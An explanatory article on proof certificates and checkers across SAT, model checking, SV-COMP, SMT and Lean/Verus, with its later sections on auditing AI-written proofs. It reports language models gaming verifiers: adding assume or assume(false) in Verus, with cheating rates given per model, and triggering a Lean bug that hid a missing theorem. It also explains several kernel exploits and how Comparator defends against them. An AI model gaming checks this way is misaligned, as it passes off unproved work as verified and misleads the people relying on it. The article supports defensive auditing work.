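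Both formats let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps the checker's work manageable. A mistaken deletion cannot make a false proof pass, since removing a clause never makes a formula harder to satisfy. The formats also allow some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver can introduce a new variable z and add clauses that define it as "x and y". The letters RAT stand for "resolution asymmetric tautology", the rule that allows these steps.

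*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT and a two-stage workflow. A fast, unverified tool such as drat-trim converts the DRAT proof to LRAT, and a formally verified checker tests the result. Users don't have to trust the converter. It can even turn an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof, in which case the formula is still unsatisfiable.

*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) extends the verified checker cake_lpr to a more compact proof format. CakeML is a programming language with a formally verified compiler, so cake_lpr's correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs. According to SAT Competition documentation, the theorem guarantees that if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula. The theorem assumes that the processor and operating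 system behave as CakeML models them. It also allows the program to run out of memory, in which case there is no verdict.

### False proofs that unverified checkers accept

Some users rely on an unverified checker alone. Philipp had AI agents write two LRAT checkers with machine-checked proofs of soundness, and tested them and several existing checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Three of the existing checkers accepted invalid proofs of unsatisfiability for satisfiable formulas.

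- lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause whose hints do not lead to a failure, or that has no hints at all. It accepted a proof against the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, although x₂ = true satisfies both. The tests produced 229 cases of this kind.
- lrat-trim 0.2.0 can accept a false proof if the formula contains a clause that is always true, such as x ∨ ¬x, and the proof misuses it as a hint.
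- drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base 8. If a formula consists of x₈ and ¬x₁₀, and the second clause is written as −010, drat-trim reads it as ¬x₈ and finds a contradiction.

Formulas rarely contain leading zeros, so the drat-trim bug matters mainly if someone sets out to deceive. The lrat-check bug is more serious because it can occur with ordinary formulas. Someone had reported it and proposed a fix before Philipp rediscovered it.

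### Time, disk space and pseudo-Boolean proofs

The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) requires every main-track solver to write proofs. If the checker runs out of time, the problem counts as unsolved (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2024 rules also disqualified any solver that produced an incorrect proof (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024). Solvers whose techniques do not yet support proofs can enter an experimental track, but they have to outperform leading main-track solvers to win an award.

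Proof files can be large. The 206 LRAT proofs in Philipp's tests took up 21 GB, and the largest was 4.6 GB. A solver can avoid storing a proof by sending each step directly to the checker. *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty hexagon, did this with the solver CaDiCaL and cake_lpr. Sending the steps directly added little running time.

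Verified checking can also be fast. On one thread, Philipp's faster checker matched the speed of lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the 29 proofs that both processed, but its guarantee relies on an unverified compiler. All the times come from one busy laptop, so they are rough.

Parallel solvers are harder to check because many copies exchange clauses as they run. *FMCAD'26* (2026), from SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, announces a formally verified system that checks each clause during the run and takes less than 20% longer than unverified real-time checking. That figure doesn't include the time that real-time checking itself adds. In the 2026 competition, a parallel entry with real-time checking did significantly worse than its unchecked counterpart, according to SAtRes (2026). The checked entry also used the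 solver CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the checking may not be the main reason.

Clauses are awkward for arguments that involve counting. Pseudo-Boolean solvers instead use inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1, and the proof checker VeriPB can add, divide and round them. For example, adding a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1 gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at least 2. The addition works as in a Farkas certificate, and the rounding is the kind of step VIPR allows. VeriPB has a formally verified companion, CakePB, and SAT solvers can use both, according to documentation from the SAT Competition (2026).

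These proofs can take a lot of storage and time to check. CRIL, the French laboratory that runs the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, planned to allow each sequential solver one hour per problem, with up to 100 GB for the proof and five hours for VeriPB to check it. The roughly 30 solvers in the 2026 competition generated more than 5 TB of proofs, of which CRIL (2026) counted 700 GB as useful.

### A second circuit as a certificate

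A hardware model checker decides whether a digital circuit can ever reach a bad state. If the circuit can, the certificate is a sequence of inputs that a simulator replays. If it cannot, the certificate is a second circuit, called a witness circuit, with an inductive property. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

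For example, suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at every tick and returns to 0 after 6. The claim is that it never shows 5. This claim is not inductive, because a counter at 3 would move to 5. A witness circuit can keep just the lowest bit, which starts at 0 and never changes, and use the property "the lowest bit is 0". The checker, Certifaiger, then tests five conditions:

1. Every starting state of the counter matches a starting state of the witness.
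2. Every step of the counter matches a step of the witness.
3. The witness's property implies the claim. Here, a number whose lowest bit is 0 is even, so it is not 5.
4. The property holds at the start.
5. Every step preserves the property.

Certifaiger uses the SAT solver Kissat to search for a violation of each of the five conditions, and accepts the certificate if Kissat returns "unsatisfiable" for all five. It also quickly checks that the witness's starting values do not depend on each other circularly. The result therefore depends on a SAT solver, and Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified certificate checker as a future goal.

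The requirement exposed many bugs before the 2024 competition began. The organizers ran the model checkers on many random circuits, and at first every checker produced invalid certificates. The organizers sent small failing examples to the developers, and most of the checkers then passed thousands of tests.

In the competition, 44 of 1,536 certificates (about 3%) were invalid, all from four tools. Of these, 23 were input sequences that failed on replay, and the other 21 were witness circuits that failed one of the conditions. An invalid certificate does not prove that the answer was wrong, but in eight cases the tool called a circuit unsafe when another model checker had proved it safe, so the tool's answer was probably wrong.

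Checking the certificates added between 2% and 66% to the running time, depending on the tool, and 34% for the winner, ric3. A typical witness circuit was 1.74 times as large as the original. One witness circuit had more than 7 million gates, though the original had fewer than 2,000, and checking it took less than 15 minutes.

The rule also excluded abc, the strongest competitor since 2008, because it could not produce certificates. This did not leave the competition with a weaker winner. Froleyks and colleagues compared abc with the winner, ric3, on the 324 problems from the 2020 competition. ric3 solved 296 within an hour each, including the time for checking, while abc solved 261 without certificates.

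The HWMCC (2025) rules required certificates for both "safe" and "unsafe" answers in the safety track for circuits described bit by bit. For circuits described with larger units, such as whole numbers, only "unsafe" answers needed certificates.

### Error paths and tests for C programs

C is much more complicated than a list of clauses, and no single proof format covers the many ways to verify a C program. SV-COMP therefore asks each verifier for a witness, a partial certificate. A second tool, called a validator, tries to re-derive the result using the witness.

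According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, a verifier earns two points for a correct proof of safety and one for a correct report of a violation. It loses 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. The organizers know the right answer for each program in advance, but where a witness is required, a right answer earns nothing unless a validator confirms it.

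A violation witness describes an error path. Suppose a program reads an integer x and calls an error function if x × x equals 49. A precise witness gives x = 7. A vaguer one records only that the program takes the branch to the error function, so the validator has to find a suitable x.

Execution-based validation turns the path into a test. The validator generates a little code that supplies the value 7 wherever the program reads an input, then compiles the program and runs it. If the run reaches the error function, the violation is real, at least for that compiler and machine. If it doesn't, the witness may still be right, because it may have left out an input that the validator filled in with the wrong value, or the error may depend on the order in which parallel threads run.

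Tests are fast but decide few cases. In the category on reachable errors, ConcurrentWitness2Test decided 2,784 of 35,069 violation witnesses in the oldest format, averaging about two seconds each. SV-COMP counted 26 of its confirmations as wrong. That count may overstate its errors, since validators often vote on which witnesses are correct, and several analyses can outvote a single successful test.

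### Why correctness is harder to validate

One bad run is enough to prove a violation, but a correctness claim covers every run, and its witness usually contains invariants. The validator has to prove these invariants, because assuming a false one could make a faulty program look safe.

True invariants can still be of little help. For the loop in the first section, a validator given the true but non-inductive invariant −m ≤ a ≤ m still has to find the bound on `a` in terms of the pass number j. If the witness contains only trivial invariants, the validator has to redo the whole proof.

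For 2026, Beyer and Strejček cut the time limit for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to push verifiers towards more useful invariants. The limit for violation witnesses was 1.5 minutes. In the category on reachable errors, the validator CPAchecker averaged about 29 seconds per correctness witness it decided and 15 seconds per violation witness in the newer formats.

Many correctness claims had no usable witness. SV-COMP did not require one for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complex data structures in memory, or for claims that a program uses memory safely. For these, it compared the verifier's answer with the known one, a check that is impossible for new software because the right answer isn't known.

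### How many witnesses the validators confirmed

SV-COMP classified a witness as correct or wrong if at least two validators reached a verdict and at least 75% of them agreed. If the verifier's answer contradicted the known answer, the witness counted as wrong without a vote. Most of the remaining witnesses had no agreed verdict. The table adds up the results that SV-COMP (2026) published for C programs.

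| Witnesses | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90,100 (66%) | 15,654 (11%) | 30,448 (22%) |
| Violation, newer formats | 17,823 (33%) | 14,480 (27%) | 21,753 (40%) |
| Violation, oldest format | 44,642 (28%) | 36,554 (23%) | 75,854 (48%) |
| All | 152,565 (44%) | 66,688 (19%) | 128,055 (37%) |

Correctness witnesses appear to do better, but they come only from the kinds of program that validators can handle. The mix of entrants also affects the results. In the Hardness group of programs, all 16,274 violation witnesses were wrong, accounting for almost a quarter of the wrong witnesses in the table.

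A claim can also count as "wrong" even if no validator detected the error. The 2026 benchmarks included 1,291 false correctness claims about Intel's TDX module, security software that isolates virtual machines. CPAchecker refuted six of them, and no other validator refuted any. To refute such a claim, a validator has to find a bug that the verifier missed. Without the known answers, nearly all of these claims would have stayed undecided.

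A verifier earns points for an answer if just one validator confirms it, so the results are better on that measure. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, received points for 16,550 answers. Another 736 of its answers were right but unconfirmed, and 10 were wrong, so an answer that lacked a required confirmation was far more likely to be right than wrong. ESBMC-kind lost more to missing confirmations. In the category on reachable errors, it gave no wrong answers, but a quarter of its right answers earned no points because no validator confirmed them.

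The validators used 8 years of processor time, and the verifiers used 9. Some of the validators' checks are less independent than they look, because UAutomizer and CPAchecker each entered as both a verifier and a validator, and Beyer and Strejček mention no rule against a tool confirming its own witnesses.

### Comparing SMT solvers

Many program verifiers pass logical questions to SMT solvers such as Z3, which extend SAT solving to numbers, arrays and other data. Proof logs are harder to produce for SMT than for SAT, because a proof must also justify each simplification of the formula and each fact about arithmetic. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual competition for these solvers, has a track that validates the values behind "satisfiable" answers, but according to Froleyks and colleagues, SMT competitions had no universal standard for certificates as of 2025.

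Developers therefore also compare solvers with each other. A program called a fuzzer generates random formulas, gives each one to two solvers, and reports any formula for which one answers "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable". At least one solver must be wrong. If the values supplied with the "satisfiable" answer satisfy the formula, the "unsatisfiable" answer was wrong. If they do not, the solver that supplied them has a bug, but the formula may still be satisfiable.

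Philipp checked several solvers against the solver cvc5, exhaustive searches of small cases, and verified checkers. One problem asked for a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in every version tried, from 5.1.0 on.

Comparing a solver with itself under different settings can also reveal errors. The solver clasp, which handles a related kind of logic program, reported a minimum objective value of (1, 2) for one problem. With another setting, it found the true minimum, (1, −2). The bug affects only a type of rule that gringo, the program that usually prepares clasp's input, always rewrites, so a fuzzer that sends its tests through gringo would never trigger it.

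Two solvers can also agree on a wrong answer. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language, one expression can define several names at once, and each definition uses the names' old meanings. Suppose x can have any value, and an expression defines a new x as 0 and y as x, then asks whether y can be 1. It can, because y refers to the old x. Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 used the new x instead, which makes y equal to 0, and both returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula that depended on this rule. A fuzzer that compared only these two solvers would have missed the error. Aina Niemetz and Mathias Preiner worked on both solvers, so a shared error is not surprising.

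A valid proof log does not show that the solver interpreted its input correctly. An SMT script can add an assumption and later withdraw it. For example, a script might state x > 0, add x < 0, withdraw x < 0, and then check whether the remaining statement is satisfiable. It is, but a new solver called Sundance kept both statements active after the withdrawal. For scripts like this one, it answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof, which Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted. Philipp's checkers for SMT proofs prevent this by reading the original script directly and rejecting any proof that uses a withdrawn assumption.

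## Auditing Lean proofs for gaps and hidden assumptions

A proof in Lean can also be logically valid and still depend on something unproved. Lean translates the text a person or language model writes into a proof term, which spells out every logical step, and the kernel checks that term. The translation, called elaboration, settles details the text leaves open, such as whether + means addition of numbers or of matrices. It also runs tactics, small programs that build parts of the proof. A bug in a tactic is usually harmless because the kernel rejects the faulty term. Lean saves the results in a compiled file, which other files can import.

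The Lean reference manual describes four checks, from the most convenient to the strictest. Each also protects against the problems that the earlier ones cover.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished steps and `sorry` in the theorem itself, and mistakes in tactics |
| Axiom listing | Catches `sorry` and extra axioms in anything the theorem depends on |
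| lean4checker | Catches theorems that entered the compiled file without the kernel's approval |
| Comparator | Catches deliberate deception, including a changed statement |

Which check is enough depends on who wrote the proof. The manual defines an honest author as someone who is trying to produce a valid proof but may make mistakes. A malicious proof contains code designed to mislead. Lean's maintainers classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and recommend Comparator for any proof that might be malicious.

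In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, produced some that triggered a bug in Lean. The proofs used an ordinary tactic and contained nothing obviously suspicious, but Lean left the theorem out of its records and reported no error. lean4checker would not have caught this, because it checks the theorems in a compiled file and can't detect that one is missing. Rute (2025) explained in *A better Lean checker* that a model trying millions of things during training can find a bug by chance and then learn to repeat whatever works.

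### Finding every `sorry`

The check marks cover one theorem at a time. Take this file:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms result
```

Lean warns about `helper`, but `result` gets its check marks because its own proof is complete. If `helper` were in an imported file, a reader of `result` might never see the warning. The command on the last line shows the gap by listing every axiom that `result` depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses for `sorry`.

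An ordinary mathematical proof may list up to three axioms, which the manual calls benign:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when ½ and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has at least one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. A custom axiom might be a well-known theorem that the author hasn't yet formalized, or it might be false, in which case the proof doesn't establish the result.

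Rute knew of two bugs that made the listing command produce misleading lists, one of which hid a `sorry`. lean4checker would have rejected the proof in both cases, since it replays everything in the compiled file through the kernel. A clean listing is therefore better evidence if lean4checker has also passed the file.

### Calculations that the kernel does not check

Some proofs contain long calculations. To prove that a particular number is prime, for example, an author can use the tactic `decide`, which works through the logical definition of "prime" step by step. A faster variant, `native_decide`, compiles and runs the calculation, then adds the answer to the proof as an axiom that the kernel doesn't check.

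This puts Lean's compiler in the trusted base. It also puts many pieces of hand-written code there, because Lean often pairs a function's logical definition with a faster program that is supposed to give the same results. If the two disagree, someone can use `native_decide` to prove a falsehood. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss wrote that Lean contained hundreds of these replacements and that they were very unlikely to all be correct.

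The axiom listing shows when a proof relies on a calculation done by compiled code. Up to Lean 4.28, every such calculation appeared under one name, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since Lean 4.29, each has its own axiom, so an auditor can see how many there are. External checkers can't repeat the calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a case where the two versions of a function gave different results. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had announced a full Lean proof of 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a “proof” that fits in a screenshot, with blue check marks.

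The trick relies on a function that extracts part of a string. The proof calls it to extract one byte at a position far beyond the end of the string.

1. By the logical definition, the piece is empty, and Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
2. The compiled code returns the whole string, so `native_decide` proves that the same piece reads "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

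The proof's axiom listing included a fourth axiom besides the three standard ones, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which meant that the theorem depended on a compiled calculation. The listing can't show whether such a calculation is wrong, but an auditor who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof without knowing about the string bug.

That rule also rejects honest work. Philipp mentions a project verifying cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library, where part of the proof relies on Lean's compiler in the same way. The project's users can rewrite those steps for the kernel, which may be slow, or accept the compiler as part of the trusted base. According to the manual, the second option is generally reasonable for one specific calculation inside a well-known tactic.

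The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the kernel worked correctly throughout. Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Neither the axiom listing nor lean4checker can verify that a file proves the theorem its reader has in mind. Rute gives a two-line example that redefines + as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The file passes both checks, and Lean still displays the statement as 1 + 0 = 0.

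One remedy is to compare the submission with a statement from a trusted source. SafeVerify, a tool by a Lean user known as GasStationManager, takes two compiled files, one containing the intended theorem with `sorry` for its proof and the other containing the submission. It checks that the statements match, replays the submission through the kernel, and allows only the three standard axioms. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, some entries on the leaderboard for PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, were verified with SafeVerify.

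Comparator, which Lean's own developers built, follows the same idea but treats the submission as hostile from the start. Reservoir's *Comparator* page describes how it works:

1. The user writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement, and lists the axioms that a proof may use.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's code can change on the computer.
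3. A separate program exports the compiled submission as text. Comparator reads that text and never loads the compiled file into its own memory.
4. Comparator confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in the challenge and the submission.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. Lean's kernel rechecks the proof. The user can also have a second kernel check it, called nanoda, which other developers wrote in Rust.

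Step 4 catches the redefined + and a missing theorem, as in the DeepSeek case. Step 5 would stop the Trail of Bits proof. Step 6 catches theorems that the submission's code added without a proof, and a second kernel helps if Lean's own kernel has a bug.

The user still has to get the challenge file right. Reservoir also warns against compiling the submission on the same machine beforehand, since the submission's code could have altered the challenge. A person also needs to read any challenge that leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, if a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true or false, a solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator accepts this even though it doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true.

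Comparator can also fail on legitimate input. Gross (2025), in *comparator*, reported a crash on the standard axiom `Quot.sound` in a very small test file. Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, suspected that the cause was code Comparator shares with lean4checker. Larger files usually avoid the problem because they have already loaded the definition missing from the small file.

In October 2025, Böving answered Rute's questions about Comparator's size and speed in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). Excluding safeguards, Comparator's own logic took 176 lines. Checking a recent proof about a problem posed by Paul Erdős took 20 seconds on one processor core, mostly for sandboxed compiling and exporting.

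A twenty-second check is fast enough for a final verdict on an important theorem but too slow for training a language model, because expensive processors sit idle until each batch of proofs has a score. Developers therefore want faster checkers for training, such as Axiom Math's *verify proof*. This checker relies on Lean's environment behaving correctly, which a creative adversary could exploit, according to its documentation. Rute worried that models trained with weak checks would learn to exploit Lean without anyone noticing. A strict check at the end will reject the resulting false proofs, but only after the model has learned to write them.

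### A malformed number

Comparator's caution about compiled files proved justified in January 2026, when Hanson (2026) posted another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The proof's code put a malformed number in Lean's memory, and Lean's fast arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory comparisons involving that number.

The axiom listing for the false proof showed only `propext`, fewer axioms than many valid proofs use. lean4checker and SafeVerify also accepted the proof, because both load compiled files directly, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator rejected it because the export in step 3 wrote the malformed number as an ordinary one. When Comparator read that number back, the contradiction was gone and the proof failed.

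GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool was supposed to ban definitions marked "unsafe", but it looked for them after the replay, which had already skipped them. Böving expected that a skilled attacker could still find similar attacks on any checker that loads compiled files, because Lean follows the memory addresses in these files without checking them. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user.

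Hanson pointed out that someone could in principle have used the proof to collect rewards on a website that pays for proofs. The site was still using play money because its developer wasn't yet confident that the checking was robust.

### The same audit in Dafny and Verus

Program verification has the same problem. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. A programmer specifies what each function should do and adds hints, such as loop invariants, and the verifier uses an SMT solver to check whether the code meets the specification. Both tools have an `assume` command, which tells the verifier to take a claim as true without proof. Like `sorry`, it is useful in unfinished work, but if someone forgets to remove it, the verifier can accept incorrect code.

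*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows how a language model used it in Verus. In simplified form, the program was:

```
below_threshold(list, t)
must return: true exactly when every element is below t

    for each x in list:
        if x >= t: return false
    assume(every element of list is below t)
    return true
```

This program is correct, but the model skipped the proof. Verus accepts it because the model assumed exactly what the loop was supposed to establish. Verus would also accept the program with the loop deleted, although that version returns true for every list. A blunter shortcut is `assume(false)`, which lets the verifier prove anything after it.

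Verus has other commands with a similar effect. `admit` skips a proof, and `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's stated behaviour without checking its code. An auditor can't ban them all, because real projects need some of them for code the verifier can't check. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* instead compares the program before and after the model edits it, and rejects the new version if the model has added an assumption.

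People also leave assumptions in their proofs. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a first attempt to verify a linked list by hand ended with nine `assume` statements, all about whether every item could still be reached after the list changed.

Unproved claims can also turn out to be false. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a file from Atmosphere, an operating system that its developers were still verifying. Ten of the 13 lemmas in the file had no proof. The model proved the file, but only after identifying five lemmas whose statements needed changes, and human experts agreed with all five. One lemma stated that if you remove the first item from a list, its value no longer appears in the rest. The list [1, 1] is a counterexample. A proof that relied on this lemma would not have established its conclusion, even if Verus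 had accepted it.

Some recent systems build the audit into their workflow. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) runs the model that writes proofs, the model that reviews them and the scripts that accept them under three separate user accounts. Only the scripts can add a proof to the finished work, and they first check for new assumptions and changes to the specification. When testing other models, *TLA-Verus* inserts only the body of each model's proof into the original file, so the model cannot alter the problem.

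*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) creates test problems by removing proofs from finished projects and putting `assume(false)` in place of each removed lemma proof. Verus would accept such a lemma with no further work, so a problem counts as solved only if a second program also finds no shortcuts, weakened specifications or changes to the code.

### How often models add assumptions

Yang and colleagues measured how often language models cheat on Verus tasks taken from real software. Their standard instructions forbid new assumptions and tell the model to run a cheat checker before it finishes. Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With it, every model's rate fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to occur when the model could not find a proof.

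Weaker models don't necessarily cheat more. In the main tests, GPT-5 had the lowest cheating rate even though it solved only 50% of the tasks, compared with 64% for Sonnet 4 and 81% for Sonnet 4.5. It also gave up more readily than the two Claude models, which may partly explain its lower cheating rate.

Philipp cites a similar figure from an earlier system, AutoVerus, which rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one task can involve many candidates. In another system, AlphaVerus, the model learned to pass the verifier with `assume(false)`. All of these numbers come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models do this. Still, counting only Verus's approvals would have overstated those models' success. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests models in Dafny, Verus and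 Lean, therefore screens their answers for `assume(false)`, `sorry` and other shortcuts before it runs the verifier.

Audit programs can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Yang and colleagues found that their cheat checker sometimes rejected correct proofs. Each of Philipp's verified programs has a trust manifest that lists a reason for every remaining `sorry`, axiom and `assume`, and an audit program fails if the code and the manifest don't match. To test the audit program, Philipp hid four forbidden shortcuts in the code, and it missed two. One was an `assume(false)` in an included file with an extension the program didn't scan. The other was an `external_body` command split across two lines, which the program missed because it searched one line at a time.

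In both cases Verus then accepted a function that violated its specification. After repairs, the audit program caught all four shortcuts. It still searches the source text, so it can miss an assumption that appears only when Rust expands a macro or runs a build script. Lean's axiom listing doesn't have this weakness because it follows the finished proof term, where the assumption has to appear however the author wrote it.

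## The false Collatz disproof that passed two Lean checkers

An axiom listing is only as reliable as the kernel that checked the proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Its axiom listing was empty. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, the Rust kernel that Comparator can run as a second check. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in each kernel.

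The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Extensive testing has found no exception, so a real disproof would have been major news.

### How the proof came apart

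On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel and cut it down to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. This removed any doubt that the kernel was at fault. A disproof of an open conjecture might be right, but a proof of `False` can only come from a bug or a contradictory assumption. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

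People exposed the proof by examining it rather than by running another checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* sets out a bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, about future incidents of this kind. In a comment, Max writes that Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses a different proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. He adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. On this account, Kumar knew the disproof was false and meant it as a demonstration. The release notes for the fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), also credit Kumar with discovering the bug.

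The usual audits would not have caught the disproof. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove 0 = 1. That proof contained no `sorry`, listed no axioms and ran under Lean's strictest kernel setting. Replaying the compiled file through the kernel did not expose it. According to the release notes, the bug also worked against Comparator. Of the four checks in the Lean manual, then, only Comparator could have stopped such a proof, and only if it also ran an up-to-date nanoda.

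Lean 4.32.2, dated July 28, contains the fix. Brossard wrote in an advisory on August 2 that no stable release had it yet, which was wrong.

### An argument that Lean's kernel never checked

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the kernel checks that each expression's type fits the place where a proof uses it. Users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a family tree could consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. Lean calls this a nested type because the type being defined appears inside another type, "list of family trees".

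The kernel handles a nested type by replacing the inner part with a simpler stand-in and checking that instead. Kumar's proof exploited what the stand-in leaves out. For example, a box type might take two arguments: the type of thing it holds, and a label that has no effect on its contents.

```
definition:              a Tree is built from a Box of Trees, with label b
stand-in for the Box:    holds Trees
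```

The label b has no effect on what the box holds, so it does not appear in the stand-in. The kernel checked only the stand-in, so an author could use a meaningless expression for b and the kernel would still accept the whole definition. Later steps of a proof could then use that definition to derive `False`.

Nobody could do this by writing the definition as ordinary Lean source, because the elaborator, which translates source text for the kernel, checks such arguments and rejects bad ones. Kumar's proof avoided this check by using a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

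### Why nanoda accepted it too

Nanoda did check the label, so the proof needed a meaningless expression that nanoda would accept, and it used a faulty projection. A projection reads one field of a record and specifies the type that record should have. Suppose a Door record holds a yes/no value for whether the door is open, and a Parcel record holds a weight. "Field 0 of the Door p" makes no sense if p is a parcel. A checker that uses the name "Door" without checking the type of p will treat the parcel's weight as a yes/no value.

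The older version of nanoda did not check the type name. Jeremy Chen reported this bug, and the fix came out about a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. Kumar's proof put a faulty projection in a place that Lean's kernel did not check.

| Kernel | Checks the unused argument? | Checks the projection's type name? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, before the fix | No | Not in that argument |
| nanoda, a week old | Yes | No |
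| nanoda, up to date | Yes | Yes |

Neither bug alone would have gotten the proof past both kernels. A different kind of error in the unused argument would have passed Lean but failed in nanoda. A faulty projection elsewhere in the proof would have passed the old nanoda but failed Lean's ordinary type check. An up-to-date nanoda checks the argument and rejects the proof because the type name doesn't match. The fix was already a few days old when Kumar published, so nanoda could have rejected the proof that day.

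Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same files, includes the exploit as *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Fifteen of the 19 entries reject it, and nanoda does so in 2 milliseconds. The kernel from Lean 4.28.0, kept there for comparison, accepts it.

Published descriptions disagree about the main fault. Brossard's advisory identifies it as the mismatched projection, while the Arena page calls the projection only the payload. De Moura's explanation supports the Arena's version, because the repair makes Lean's kernel type-check the argument it used to skip. The exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes matched. A hash is a short number computed from an expression to speed up storage and comparison. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the entry for this bug in a public catalogue of security flaws,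 describes the matching hashes as a way to reach the flaw, not its cause.

Two unrelated bugs came to light within about a week, which is suspicious. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find this bug had recently become available. If the model did read the report, a public fix to one checker helped someone fool both. The users at risk were those who had not yet updated nanoda, and the release notes urge anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to keep it up to date.

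### The dispute over metaprogramming

The exploit needed a metaprogram, but de Moura calls proposals to remove or restrict metaprogramming in Lean misguided. An attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing a compiled file directly or altering Lean's memory. Lean's design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition regardless of where it comes from.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, knows they can be dangerous because they can change what the word `theorem` does or replace the part of Lean that reads commands. But he argues that the same access helps investigators, who can convert each definition in a suspicious proof back into source text and see whether Lean still accepts it. With the Collatz exploit, this produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Even inspecting the definition in Lean's interactive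 display causes an error. Investigators can run such tests safely on the text file that Comparator exports, since it contains no code that Lean would execute.

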